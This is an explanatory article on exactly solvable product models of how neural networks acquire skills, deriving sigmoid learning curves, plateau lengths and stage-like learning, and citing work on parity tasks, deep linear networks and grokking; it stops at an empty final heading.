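# Solvable product models of how skills emerge with training time, data and model size

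## What the models try to explain

Solvable product models are small mathematical descriptions of how a neural network acquires a skill during training. A skill here means one separable thing a network can learn to do, such as adding two numbers or continuing a pattern. In these models, skill strength is how strongly the network's output correlates with the right answers for that skill, and it equals a product of numbers that training adjusts. Under a few simplifying assumptions, an explicit formula describes how the strength changes during training. It stays near zero for a long time, rises quickly, then levels off. Researchers are interested in the formula because real networks often produce curves of roughly this shape.

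The pattern is usually called emergence. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) uses the word for cases where a network seems to acquire an ability suddenly with more training time, data or parameters. Researchers can study the effect of training time by tracking a single network as it trains. To study the effect of data or model size, they train many networks, each with more data or more parameters than the last, and compare the trained networks.

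*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a recent case of the first kind. The team gave models from Pythia, a family of small open language models, a prompt that counts from 1 to 9, starts again at 1 and stops at 8, so the right continuation is 9. The probability that a model gave to 9 stayed very small through much of training and then jumped between one saved copy of the model and the next. The team tested five model sizes, with ten training runs per size that differed in their random starting values. Some of the smaller models never made the jump, but all ten runs at each of the two largest sizes did, and larger models jumped earlier on average. The timing still varied a good deal between runs of the same size, so any formula for the curve will need the starting values as an input.

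An artificial setting gives a cleaner example for data and model size. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on 500 puzzles and looked at each puzzle separately. Each puzzle had a rough threshold for the amount of data, and another for the number of parameters, below which the networks failed and above which they succeeded. Average performance over all the puzzles improved smoothly, with no such thresholds.

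That smooth average is half of the puzzle. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, followed 91 simple tasks through the training of nine language models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, and found that copying text came early and multi-step arithmetic late. Someone who watched only the models' overall error would have seen none of this. So a good account has to produce a long flat stretch and a fast rise for the single skill, and it also has to make both disappear from the average. (Some researchers suspect that part of the abruptness comes from the choice of score and not from the network, a dispute that needs its own treatment.)

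### Training in miniature

A neural network is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. Large language models have billions of parameters, but one is enough to show how training works. Suppose a model predicts the price of apples as *w* times their weight in kilograms, where *w* is the only parameter. The true price is 3 per kilogram, and *w* starts at 1.

The loss is a number that measures how wrong the model is. A common choice is half the squared error, here ½(3 − *w*)², which equals 2 at the starting value *w* = 1. Gradient descent lowers the loss by computing its slope with respect to each parameter, then moving every parameter a small step downhill. At *w* = 1 the slope is −2, so raising *w* reduces the loss. The size of the step is the size of the slope multiplied by the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step adds 0.1 × 2 to *w*, raising it to 1.2, and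 the loss falls from 2 to 1.62. The second step raises *w* to 1.38. With a learning rate of 2.5, the first step would move *w* from 1 to 6, which is further from 3 than where it started, and the next step would move it further away still.

Theorists usually make the steps very small and very numerous, so that the sequence of jumps becomes a smooth motion. This limit is called gradient flow, and a differential equation describes it. For the apples, the equation is d*w*/d*t* = η(3 − *w*), where η (eta) is the learning rate and *t* counts steps, and its solution is *w*(*t*) = 3 − 2e^(−η*t*). The simplification introduces a small error, which shrinks as the steps get smaller. Ten real steps at a learning rate of 0.1 bring *w* to about 2.30, while the formula gives 2.26. A hundred steps at 0.01, for which the formula also gives 2.26, bring *w* to about 2.27.

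This curve has no plateau. Progress is fastest at the first step and then slows, because each update to *w* is proportional to the remaining error, which is largest at the start. A long plateau therefore needs some cause beyond gradient descent on a squared error.

Skill strength in the product models follows a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at first, rises steeply and then levels off. The number of people in a village who have heard a rumour grows this way, because few people can pass it on at first, then many can, and then hardly anyone is left to tell. The standard sigmoid is 1/(1 + e^(−*t*)), which equals 0.007 at *t* = −5, 0.12 at −2, 0.5 at 0, 0.88 at 2 and 0.993 at 5. Most of the change happens in the middle four units of time, so the curve looks like a step on a graph that covers hundreds of units.

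In a power law, one quantity varies as a fixed power of another. If the frequency of the *k*-th most common skill in the training data is proportional to *k*⁻², the second skill is a quarter as common as the first, and the tenth is a hundredth as common. Doubling the rank always divides the frequency by four. Average loss also approximately follows a power law. Michaud and colleagues measured how it falls with the number of parameters in six Pythia models and found an exponent of about 0.083, which means that doubling the parameters lowers the loss by roughly 6 per cent (a seventh, larger model did not fit the trend). Power laws and sigmoids seem hard to reconcile at first because a power law has no particular point at which the change happens, as a sigmoid does.

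To follow a skill through training, researchers need checkpoints, copies of a model saved part-way through. Each Pythia run has 154: one before training, one at each power of two from step 1 to step 512, and then one every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000. Anyone can load the checkpoint from step 20,000 and test it on a task its makers never considered. If a skill is absent at step 20,000 and present at step 21,000, the change took at most 1,000 steps, but researchers cannot tell from these checkpoints whether it was smooth.

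### The sparse parity task

Formulas for how skills emerge are hard to test on language, because nobody can list the skills a paragraph requires or count how often each one occurs. Much of the work in this area instead uses an artificial task called sparse parity. The network receives a string of bits (zeros and ones) and must output whether the number of ones in a few particular positions is odd or even. The training data contains only strings and correct answers, so the network has to learn which positions count.

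For example, the task could be to determine whether positions 2, 5 and 7 of an eight-bit string contain an even or odd number of ones. In the string 01101001, those positions hold 1, 1 and 0, so the answer is "even". Changing the bit in position 7 changes the answer to "odd", but changing a bit in any of the five irrelevant positions has no effect.

The rule fits in one sentence, but a learner gets almost no help in finding it. Suppose the learner guesses positions 2, 5 and 6 when the true ones are 2, 5 and 7. Its answer is correct only when bits 6 and 7 match, which happens half the time in random strings, so it scores 50 per cent, the same as a coin toss. Any other wrong set of positions also scores 50 per cent. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) state formally that parities over different sets of positions have zero correlation with one another,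 so accuracy doesn't show how many of the guessed positions are correct.

The task is hard because of the search, even though a small number of examples usually contains enough information to identify the hidden positions. With strings of 50 bits and three hidden positions, there are 19,600 possible sets. Each random example eliminates about half of the wrong ones, so after twenty examples the expected number of wrong sets remaining is about 0.02. A learner that could check every set against every example would therefore need very little data. But gradient descent works from averages over examples, and methods that work from noisy averages are known to need at least on the order of *n*^*k* queries to find *k* hidden positions among *n*, which here is on the order of 125,000. The bound does not apply to every algorithm. Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for solving systems of linear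 equations, finds the hidden positions quickly as long as the answers contain no errors.

Somewhat surprisingly, neural networks do learn the task. Barak and colleagues tried fifteen network designs on strings of 10, 20 and 30 bits with two to four hidden positions. With a suitable learning rate, every design reached full accuracy in at least a fifth of its random trials. Most training curves showed the familiar long plateau, with no visible progress, followed by a rapid fall in error. Two designs, both fairly wide networks with polynomial units, showed no plateau, which means that the plateau depends on the network as well as the task.

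### What a solvable model can show

A model of learning is exactly solvable if a formula gives its state at any moment of training from the starting values and the settings. In the apple-price model, for example, putting *t* = 1,000 into the solution gives *w* after a thousand steps. A real network also follows known equations, but each parameter's motion depends on many of the others, and in general the only way to learn what the network does at step 100,000 is to train it for 100,000 steps. *Neural networks* (2023), a review of the field, calls an exact solution for deep networks and arbitrary data a "gold standard" of understanding. Nobody has such a solution, but there are exact solutions for much simpler systems.

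A toy model can show that a given ingredient is enough to produce a pattern. The apple model has no plateau with one parameter, *w*. If replacing *w* with a product of two parameters produces a plateau, then multiplication is enough to cause it, without language, scale or clever architecture. The formula also gives the effect of each quantity separately, such as how much longer the plateau lasts when a skill is half as frequent. Its predictions are numerical, so experiments can show that they are wrong. In a fairly demanding test for so small a model, Nam and colleagues fit one constant to a network that trains on a single skill and then predict the curves for networks that train on five.

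The basic product model cannot show that a real network produces its curve for the same reason. Many processes produce an S-shaped curve, including the spread of the rumour in the village. In the Pythia models, Baherwani and colleagues traced the jumps to attention patterns, the weights that determine how much a language model draws on each earlier word. When they copied the patterns from just after a jump into the checkpoint just before it, most of the missing performance appeared. The basic product model contains no attention and does not explain why one pattern should be harder to find than another. Its builders also give it a large advantage by supplying the function for each skill in advance. For parity, this means that the hidden positions are already known and the model only has to learn the strength of the answer. This leaves out the search described above, and probably the most important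 thing to check is whether the formula still holds when a network has to do that search.

### From linear networks to skills

The line of work begins with Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), who studied deep linear networks in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*. Each layer of such a network only multiplies and adds, so the whole network can compute nothing more than a single layer could. Training still produced long plateaus and rapid transitions, and for well-chosen starting values they split the problem into independent pairs of numbers whose product grows along a sigmoid. The formula also came close to the curves of one nonlinear network, though they warned that this was likely to depend on the problem. Barak and colleagues (2022) used parity to test for hidden learning, and argued that gradient descent steadily strengthens the right positions while the error stays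 flat. Michaud and colleagues (2023) proposed that networks learn many discrete skills whose frequencies follow a power law, so that a smooth average loss is the sum of many separate jumps. They tested the idea on a parity dataset with many skills, but assumed how long each skill takes to learn instead of deriving it from training. Nam and colleagues (2024) derived these learning times by giving each skill its own pair of parameters, as in the linear networks, and letting the skill's frequency set the speed. They compared the resulting formulas with a two-layer network trained on the many-skill parity data. In *Position*, Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025) urged the field to solve models of this family first, arguing that layers which amplify each other's growth also explain several other puzzles of training. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues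 (2026) count solvable settings as the first of five lines of evidence that such a theory is emerging. They compare the role of these settings to that of the harmonic oscillator in physics, but concede that each of the current nonlinear toy models captures only part of how networks learn.

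## Why a product of two parameters grows in a sigmoid curve

The apple-price model had one parameter and no plateau. The smallest change that produces a plateau is to replace that parameter with the product of two parameters and train both.

Take a single skill, such as the parity of positions 2, 5 and 7. Let *g*(*x*) equal 1 when the string *x* has an even number of ones in those positions, and −1 when the number is odd. In the 2024 model of Nam and colleagues, the function *g* comes ready-made. The model's output is *ab* × *g*(*x*), where *a* and *b* are the two trainable parameters, and the correct output is *S* × *g*(*x*), where *S* is a fixed number called the target scale. Skill strength, *R*, is the average of the output times *g*. Since *g*² is always 1, *R* is simply *ab*, and the squared error on any example of the skill is (*S* − *R*)². If a share *p* of the training examples call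 on the skill, it adds this much to the average loss:

*L* = (*p*/2)(*S* − *R*)²

Training has only to bring the product *ab* up to *S*.

### The derivation

Gradient descent needs the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter. Raising *a* by a tiny amount raises *R* by *b* times that amount, so the slope with respect to *a* is −*pb*(*S* − *R*). The slope with respect to *b* is the same with *a* and *b* swapped. Under gradient flow with learning rate η, the two parameters therefore move as follows:

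d*a*/d*t* = η*pb*(*S* − *R*)

d*b*/d*t* = η*pa*(*S* − *R*)

Each parameter changes at a speed proportional to both the remaining error, *S* − *R*, and the other parameter. If *b* is 0.03, then *a* changes at 3 per cent of the speed it would have if *b* were 1 and the error were the same. When both parameters are small, both change slowly, even though the error is at its largest.

The speed of *R* follows from the product rule of calculus: d*R*/d*t* = *b* × d*a*/d*t* + *a* × d*b*/d*t*, which comes to η*p*(*a*² + *b*²)(*S* − *R*). Now suppose that *a* and *b* start equal. Their equations are then identical, so they stay equal, and *a*² and *b*² are both the same as *ab*, which is *R*. (Unequal factors, or more than two of them, change the equation and with it the length of the plateau.) That leaves an equation in *R* alone:

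d*R*/d*t* = 2η*pR*(*S* − *R*)

The spread of the rumour in the village follows the same equation, where *R* is the number of people who have heard it and *S* − *R* is the number who haven't. The rumour spreads fastest when the two groups are equal, at *R* = *S*/2.

To solve the equation, put everything that involves *R* on one side, which gives d*R*/[*R*(*S* − *R*)] = 2η*p* d*t*. The fraction 1/[*R*(*S* − *R*)] equals 1/*R* plus 1/(*S* − *R*), all divided by *S*, and each of those pieces integrates to a logarithm. The result is that ln[*R*/(*S* − *R*)] increases in a straight line with slope 2η*pS*. Put another way, the ratio of the learned part to the missing part grows exponentially, at the same rate from the first step to the last:

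*R*/(*S* − *R*) = [*R*₀/(*S* − *R*₀)] e^(2η*pSt*)

Here *R*₀ is the initial strength, which must lie between 0 and *S*. Turning both sides upside down gives *S*/*R* − 1 = (*S*/*R*₀ − 1)e^(−2η*pSt*). Adding 1 and turning both sides over again gives the sigmoid:

*R*/*S* = 1/(1 + (*S*/*R*₀ − 1)e^(−2η*pSt*))

Suppose *S* = 1, *R*₀ = 0.001 and η = *p* = 0.1. The rate 2η*pS* is then 0.02 per step, so the ratio of learned to missing strength doubles about every 35 steps. The ratio starts at 1 to 999 and reaches 1 to 9, or 10 per cent of the target strength, at about step 235. Strength reaches 50 per cent at about step 345 and 90 per cent at about step 455, so learning the first 10 per cent takes roughly half the time needed to reach 90 per cent. Using discrete gradient steps instead of the smooth formula delays these milestones by little more than a step.

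Strength keeps doubling throughout the plateau, and nothing special happens at the point where the curve seems to take off. The first 35 steps raise strength from 0.001 to 0.002, a change too small to see on an ordinary graph. Around the midpoint, the same number of steps raises it from about 0.41 to 0.59.

### The same skill with one parameter

If a single parameter *w* replaces the product, so that *R* = *w*, we get the apple-price model again. Its speed is d*w*/d*t* = η*p*(*S* − *w*), and its solution, starting from zero, is *w* = *S*(1 − e^(−η*pt*)). With the numbers from the example, the first step is the largest and adds 0.01 to the skill strength, compared with 0.00002 for the first step of the product model.

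| Step | Strength, one parameter | Strength, product | Loss remaining, one parameter | Loss remaining, product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.1% | 100% | 100% |
| 100 | 63% | 0.7% | 14% | 99% |
| 200 | 86% | 5% | 2% | 90% |
| 300 | 95% | 29% | 0.2% | 51% |
| 400 | 98% | 75% | 0.03% | 6% |
| 500 | 99% | 96% | under 0.01% | 0.2% |

The one-parameter model passes 90 per cent at step 230, about when the product model reaches 10 per cent. Both models can represent the same answers, and they minimise the same error on the same data, so the delay can only come from multiplying the two parameters.

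The last column matters because people who train networks usually watch the loss, and a quantity can be flat on one scale and busy on another. In the product model the loss has a plateau of its own. The skill's own loss, before weighting by *p*, is ½(*S* − *R*)², and substituting the sigmoid gives

½*S*²/(1 + (*S*/*R*₀ − 1)⁻¹e^(2η*pSt*))²

The exponential term is initially multiplied by roughly *R*₀/*S*, about a thousandth here, so the loss stays close to ½*S*² until the term has grown to a noticeable size. The loss falls fastest when *R* is a third of *S*, at about step 311 in the example, slightly before *R* itself rises fastest.

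The plateau also has a geometric explanation. At *a* = *b* = 0 both slopes are zero, although the loss is far from its minimum. The loss falls from there if *a* and *b* move in the same direction and rises if they move in opposite directions, so this is a saddle point. Training that starts exactly at the saddle point never moves, while training that starts nearby moves slowly until the slope steepens. The one-parameter model's loss curve has no flat point away from its minimum.

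### How a linear network splits into products

A product of two numbers is much simpler than a neural network, but the deep linear network that Saxe and colleagues solved in 2013 connects the two. A two-layer deep linear network multiplies its input *x* by a weight matrix *W*₁ and then by a second matrix *W*₂, so its output is *W*₂*W*₁*x*. Each layer's weights multiply the other's, as *a* and *b* do.

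*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) illustrates the idea with a network that learns facts about a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. Its input is the item, and its output is a list of properties, such as whether the item can move or has petals. The correlations between items and properties in the training data form a table. Singular value decomposition, a standard operation, breaks any such table into a sum of simple patterns called modes. Each mode has an input pattern, an output pattern and a number *s* for the strength of the link between them. One mode contrasts animals with plants. Its input pattern is positive for the canary and the salmon and negative for the oak and the rose, and its output pattern is positive for moving and negative for having roots. A weaker mode contrasts the bird with the fish.

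The average update to each layer is an error matrix multiplied by the other layer, just as *a*'s update was an error multiplied by *b*. The error matrix is the table of correlations minus *W*₂*W*₁ times the correlations among the inputs. Saxe and colleagues assume that the inputs are uncorrelated with one another and equally variable, which reduces the last term to *W*₂*W*₁. They then rewrite both weight matrices in terms of the modes. If the initial weights line up with the modes, each matrix becomes diagonal, with one number per mode and zeros everywhere else. The product of diagonal matrices is also diagonal, so the zeros stay zero, and each mode's pair of numbers changes independently of the others.

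Each mode reduces to one number in the first layer and one in the second, and the two stay equal if they start equal. Their product follows the same equation as skill strength, with *s* in place of *S* and a learning-speed constant in place of η*p*. The product rises along a sigmoid to *s*, and it gets there sooner for stronger modes.

The assumption about inputs fails for most raw data, since neighbouring pixels in a photograph, for example, are strongly correlated, although engineers can transform data to remove such correlations. The assumption about alignment fails at the start of training, because nobody knows the modes in advance and so nobody can line the weights up with them, but this is fairly harmless if the initial weights are small. While *W*₂*W*₁ is tiny, the error matrix is almost exactly the table of correlations, and every update pushes the layers towards the same few modes.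 The weights have mostly lined up before any mode has grown large enough to matter. Large random weights don't have this time to line up. In simulations that started from small random weights, Saxe and colleagues found that the formula described the curves accurately.

The 2018 paper also includes a control experiment, a shallow network with a single weight matrix. This network can compute everything the deep one can, but each of its modes follows the exponential curve of the one-parameter model, with no plateau. The contrast in the table above therefore also holds for linear networks with many inputs and outputs.

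The evidence is weaker for nonlinear networks. The network that Saxe and colleagues compared with their formula in 2013 had tanh units, which squash their input into the range from −1 to 1, and its curves tended to run later than predicted. In 2018 they considered an earlier simulation in which a nonlinear network learned to separate animals from plants, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally the individual items. The linear theory produces the same order, because broad distinctions account for more of the data and so have stronger modes. However, a theory could get the order right and still get the timing badly wrong. The review *Neural networks* notes that some choices that work well for training deep linear models also work well for highly nonlinear ones, which hints that the two kinds of network have something in common.

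A linear network's one advantage over the skill model is that it finds its modes in the data unaided, but it can't learn parity. A single bit is itself a parity over one position, so like any other wrong set of positions, it has zero correlation with the answer. The correlations between the input bits and the answer are therefore all zero, which leaves a linear network nothing to learn from. This is why the skill model needs a ready-made *g*. Nam and colleagues kept the linear network's multiplication and put everything nonlinear into a function that training doesn't change.

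### The dynamical feedback principle

In their 2025 position paper, Nam and colleagues generalized the effect of this multiplication as the dynamical feedback principle, which states that the size of one layer's weights sets how fast the other layers change. When the weights start small and roughly equal in size across layers, the layers slow each other down at first, then speed each other up as the weights grow.

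The team traces several phenomena to this feedback. Emergence is the most direct case, because the sigmoid already contains the delay and the rapid rise. The same reasoning applies to training runs in which the loss falls in steps, where each flat stretch is the wait before the next mode grows.

A second case is neural collapse, which occurs late in the training of image classifiers. When ResNet18 is trained to sort pictures into ten classes, its last hidden layer has hundreds of dimensions, but the pictures end up there in ten tight clusters, one per class. On the feedback account, the directions most correlated with the correct labels are the ones that grow. With ten classes, there are at most ten such directions, and if the initial weights are small, the rest stay small. The paper derives this informally and cites other work for rigorous theorems, which concern a simplified model that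 treats the last-layer features as free parameters.

The principle also predicts when feedback should be absent. Suppose *a* starts at 10 and *b* at 0, with a target of 1. Then *b* only has to reach 0.1, *a* barely moves, and *R* rises along the exponential of the one-parameter model with no plateau. Researchers call this "lazy" training, and they call training with strong feedback "rich". Lazy training also occurs when the initial weights are large compared with the target, because small changes to many weights are then enough to fit the data.

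This bears on grokking, in which a network fits its training examples perfectly but only much later does well on new ones. Nam and colleagues interpret it as a network that starts in lazy training, memorises its examples, and switches to rich training late. If that is right, making the initial weights smaller relative to the target should remove the delay. They trained a four-layer tanh network on 1,000 images of handwritten digits, with initial weights five times the usual size, and it grokked. Larger targets, smaller inputs, smaller initial weights and a scaled-down output each removed or shortened the delay. This is better evidence than a resemblance between curves, because the theory predicted these remedies and the network was not linear.

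Smaller initial weights lengthen the plateau in the two-factor formula, but they shortened the delay in the grokking experiment. These results are compatible because grokking is a gap between performance on training examples and performance on new ones, while the plateau in the skill model is a period with no visible performance on either. The feedback principle predicts that changing the same setting lengthens some delays and shortens others.

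### Do linear layers leave out too much?

One objection is that no one uses linear networks for real work, because they can compute only linear functions. A theory built on them would miss any phenomenon that depends on nonlinear units. The position paper raises this objection and concedes most of it, including that some phenomena may well need nonlinear units to explain them. It still argues for starting with linear models, citing the example of grokking. Researchers first attributed grokking to the peculiar arithmetic datasets in which they found it, but a good part of it later appeared in much simpler systems. Researchers could perhaps add the nonlinearity later as a small correction, as physicists do with systems they can almost solve.

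That seems a reasonable way to choose research projects, but it is weaker as a claim about how networks learn. Parity fits the claim poorly because the nonlinearity there can't be a small correction to the linear theory. Without the nonlinearity, there are no correlations for the feedback to amplify.

In the 2024 paper, Nam and colleagues trained a network with three hidden units to compute the parity of three bits. The units were ReLUs, which pass on positive inputs unchanged and output zero otherwise, and the team tied the weights together so that only four free parameters remained. Because the last layer adds up the units' contributions, they could split the skill strength into three parts, one for each unit, and follow each part separately. Each part rose along roughly a sigmoid, so the feedback still operated within each unit. But by the team's rough estimate, one unit grew at about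 half the speed of the other two, so the total levelled off more slowly than any single sigmoid would. They found the same slow levelling off in larger networks trained on several parity skills, where the two-factor formula predicted well when a skill would appear but less well when the network would finish learning it.

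## What sets the length of the plateau

The two-factor sigmoid reaches half of its target when (*S*/*R*₀ − 1)e^(−2η*pSt*) equals 1. Solving for *t* gives the time to half strength:

*t* = ln(*S*/*R*₀ − 1)/(2η*pS*)

In the earlier example, with *S* = 1, *R*₀ = 0.001 and η = *p* = 0.1, the delay is 345 steps. Halving the skill's frequency doubles it to 691. Lowering *R*₀ instead would have the same effect only if it fell from a thousandth to a millionth, because the delay depends on *R*₀ only through its logarithm. If two skills of this kind emerge at very different times, the cause is therefore more likely to be a difference in frequency or target scale than in initial strength.

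Takeoff, defined here as when *R* passes 5 per cent of *S*, comes ln 19/(2η*pS*) steps before the halfway point, which is 147 steps in the example. This gap doesn't depend on *R*₀, so a smaller *R*₀ shifts the whole curve later without changing its shape.

### More than two factors

Deep networks multiply more than two layers together. Suppose that skill strength is a product of *L* factors, all equal to *a*, so that *R* = *a*^*L*. The slope for each factor now contains the other *L* − 1 factors, which gives d*a*/d*t* = η*pa*^(*L*−1)(*S* − *R*). Multiplying by *La*^(*L*−1) and replacing *a* with *R*^(1/*L*) gives the speed of *R*:

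d*R*/d*t* = *L*η*pR*^(2−2/*L*)(*S* − *R*)

With *L* = 1 this is the one-parameter model, and with *L* = 2 it is the equation behind the sigmoid. During a two-factor plateau, strength doubles at regular intervals. With more factors, the exponent on *R* is above 1, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. With four factors, starting at a hundredth of the strength makes the first doubling take ten times as long.

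While *R* is small, *S* − *R* is close to *S*, and the equation is easy to integrate. For *L* above 2, the plateau lasts about

*t* ≈ *R*₀^(−(1−2/*L*))/((*L* − 2)η*pS*)

The plateau length now depends on the starting value *a*₀ of each factor through a power instead of a logarithm. It is proportional to 1/*a*₀ for three factors and to 1/*a*₀² for four. The table uses *S* = 1 and η*p* = 1.

| Factors | Time to half strength, *a*₀ = 0.01 | Time to half strength, *a*₀ = 0.005 | Time from 10% to 90% |
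|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 |
| 3 | about 100 | about 200 | 2.0 |
| 4 | about 5,000 | about 20,000 | 1.8 |

The rise takes about two units of time in every row. On a graph of the whole four-factor run, the rise would look like a vertical line, although the equation contains no jump.

The rows differ partly because four factors of 0.01 have a much smaller product than two. If every model starts from the same strength, *R*₀ = 0.0001, the times are about 4.6, 21 and 50. Depth still lengthens the plateau, but by much less.

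### Unequal factors

So far the factors have started equal. If *a* and *b* differ, the two-factor model still has an exact equation. Both *a*² and *b*² change at the speed 2η*pR*(*S* − *R*), so their difference, *c* = *a*² − *b*², stays at its starting value throughout training. The speed of *R* is η*p*(*a*² + *b*²)(*S* − *R*), and since (*a*² + *b*²)² equals *c*² + 4*R*², this becomes

d*R*/d*t* = η*p*(*S* − *R*)√(*c*² + 4*R*²)

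If *c* is zero, the square root is 2*R* and *R* follows the sigmoid again. If |*c*| is much larger than 2*S*, the square root hardly changes, and *R* follows the exponential of the one-parameter model. For values in between, |*c*| sets a minimum speed, so *R* no longer has to grow from almost nothing by repeated doubling. The next table uses the numbers from the 345-step example. Every row starts at strength 0.001, and only the split between the factors differs.

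| Starting *a* | Starting *b* | *c* | Steps to 5% | Steps to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.032 | 0.032 | 0 | 198 | 345 |
| 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.01 | 142 | 289 |
| 0.32 | 0.003 | 0.1 | 44 | 181 |
| 1.0 | 0.001 | 1 | 5 | 60 |

Initial strength alone doesn't determine the plateau's length, so anyone fitting the sigmoid to a real curve could mistake an imbalance for a stronger start.

The square root also makes the distinction between "lazy" and "rich" training more precise. Researchers often distinguish them by the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a gradient step on one example changes the output for another. The kernel stays nearly constant in lazy training and changes a lot in rich training. For a two-factor skill, it is proportional to *a*² + *b*², which equals the square root in the equation. This sum grows a thousandfold from the balanced start, from 0.002 to 2. It roughly doubles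 from the start in the last row, so that run is only partly lazy. With *c* = 10, it would change by about 2 per cent.

Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024), in *Get rich quick*, solved a model in which the first factor, or layer, is a list of weights, one per input, and the second is a single output weight. Training now has to turn the list towards the right direction as well as adjust its size, and how it does so depends on which factor starts larger. If the output weight starts larger, the first layer learns quickly and training is lazy. If the first layer starts larger, the output weight quickly settles at the best value for the first layer's current direction, and then the first layer turns at a speed inversely proportional to the imbalance.

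In this second case, the imbalance removes one plateau but creates another. Kunin and colleagues' equation for how the first layer turns implies that the squared cosine of the angle between that layer and its target direction follows the two-factor sigmoid. If the cosine starts at 0.1 and the inputs are uncorrelated, the quick phase removes only 1 per cent of the loss. The other 99 per cent disappears only when the layer turns towards the target, and doubling the imbalance doubles that delay.

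A large |*c*| makes training lazy in the two-factor model, but not in all networks. Kunin and colleagues found that fast rich learning happens in linear networks only from balanced starts. In ReLU networks, a larger output layer can speed it up, because the set of inputs each unit responds to can change quickly while the weights barely move. The researchers trained a wide ReLU network to imitate a narrow one with 100 inputs, and a small overall scale combined with a larger output layer gave the lowest test error. The same kind of imbalance also shortened the time to grokking on modular arithmetic.

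### How small the start must be for separate stages

In stage-like training, one skill is fully learned before the next takes off. This requires the second skill's plateau to last until the first skill has finished rising, which long plateaus alone don't guarantee. In *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, Gissin, Shalev-Shwartz and Daniely (2019) worked out how small the initial strength must be for this to happen. They used the equation for *L* equal factors, with the loss scaled so that the leading *L* drops out, and compared two components with different target scales. They count learning as incremental if at some moment the larger component has reached a chosen fraction of its target (above three quarters) while the smaller is still below another chosen fraction of its own (under one quarter).

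Let *r* be the ratio of the two targets. When *r* is close to 1, the two components are learned at similar speeds, so the initial strength must be small to separate them. With two factors, the largest initial strength that separates them shrinks exponentially in 1/(*r* − 1). With three factors it shrinks only as the cube of *r* − 1, and with four as the square.

The same calculation applies to the model of Nam and colleagues, in which the skills share a target but differ in frequency. Suppose the common skill must reach 90 per cent before the rare one passes 10 per cent. With two factors, the exact condition is that *S*/*R*₀ − 1 is at least 9^((*r*+1)/(*r*−1)), where *r* is now the ratio of the frequencies. The table gives the largest initial strength that meets this condition when *S* = 1.

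| Frequency ratio | 2 factors | 3 factors | 4 factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0014 | 0.015 | 0.023 |
| 1.5 | 0.000017 | 0.0045 | 0.0097 |
| 1.2 | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.0006 | 0.0023 |

At a ratio of 1.2, the common skill takes nearly the same time to reach half strength from each of these three starts, between 10 and 12 units of 1/(η*pS*). Whatever the depth, the skills separate only if the plateau lasts about that long. With more factors, an ordinary start is enough to produce a plateau of that length.

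When skill frequencies follow a power law, neighbouring skills become closer in frequency further down the list. With the *k*⁻² frequencies of the earlier example, the tenth skill is only 1.21 times as common as the eleventh. With two factors and *R*₀ = 0.001, the condition holds between the first and second skills and between the second and third, but from the third skill on, each is still rising when the next starts to rise quickly.

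The calculation also assumes that each skill has its own equation. Gissin and colleagues describe a network where this fails, which has squaring units and is trained on the ordinary squared error. The error in one component drives the growth of all the others, so the components rise together. When a single trainable constant was added to the output, they again rose largely one after another.

### From one saddle to the next

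For one skill, the slopes are zero at the saddle *a* = *b* = 0 and again when the product equals *S*. With several skills, the slopes are therefore zero at any combination of unlearned and fully learned skills, and each combination is a saddle except the one where every skill is learned. Five skills have 32 combinations, but stage-like training starts near the one with nothing learned and passes close to only four others before all five are learned. Near each of these saddles, the loss is almost flat until another skill starts to improve quickly.

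The saddles also explain why the third factor makes so much difference. Near *a* = *b* = 0, the two-factor loss curves downwards in one direction, and small displacements in that direction grow exponentially. With three or more factors, the curvature at zero vanishes along with the gradient, so small displacements at first grow more slowly than exponentially.

Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, found a similar arrangement in networks that are not simple products. A wide network can reproduce a narrower network's best solution, for example by silencing its extra units (neurons in a fully connected layer, kernels in a convolutional layer or heads in an attention layer). The result is again a resting point, usually a saddle. Weight space also contains regions that gradient flow never leaves, on which a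 wide network can compute only what a narrower one could. Two units with identical weights, for instance, receive identical updates and stay identical. Training can move along such a region from a saddle that uses one unit to a saddle that uses two, and so on.

Zhang and colleagues identify two reasons why training stays near these paths. In linear networks, the reason is the data. Each mode grows exponentially at a rate equal to its strength, so the strongest mode outgrows the others. If the weights start at size ε, the second-strongest mode has reached about ε^(1−*s*₂/*s*₁) when the strongest is of order one, where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the strengths of the first and second modes. With ε = 0.01 and a second mode half as strong as the first, this value is 0.1, and the stages are clearly separate. It rises to 0.63 if the second mode is 90 per cent as strong, and the stages then overlap.

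In networks with squaring units, and in a simplified form of attention, units grow at different times because their random starting weights differ. Each unit contains a product of three weights, so the three-factor equation roughly describes its growth. Suppose two units have the same target scale and frequency, with *S* = 1 and η*p* = 1, but the factors of one start at 0.010 and those of the other at 0.009. At about time 100, when the first unit is nearly grown, the factors of the second are still at about 0.09. With two factors, the first unit's lead would still be only about 10 per cent when the rise began.

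The order should change with the random seed if it comes from the starting weights, but not if it comes from the data. The theorems about resting points cover all these architectures, but Zhang and colleagues call their account of how training moves between the points heuristic, and they work it out only for two-layer linear and quadratic networks. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) proves a related result about how the weights first move away from zero. Along the best escape direction, one pattern dominates the weights of each deep layer, exceeding every other pattern in layer ℓ by a factor of at least ℓ^(1/4), which is 2 at the sixteenth layer.

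### Plateaus in deep nonlinear networks

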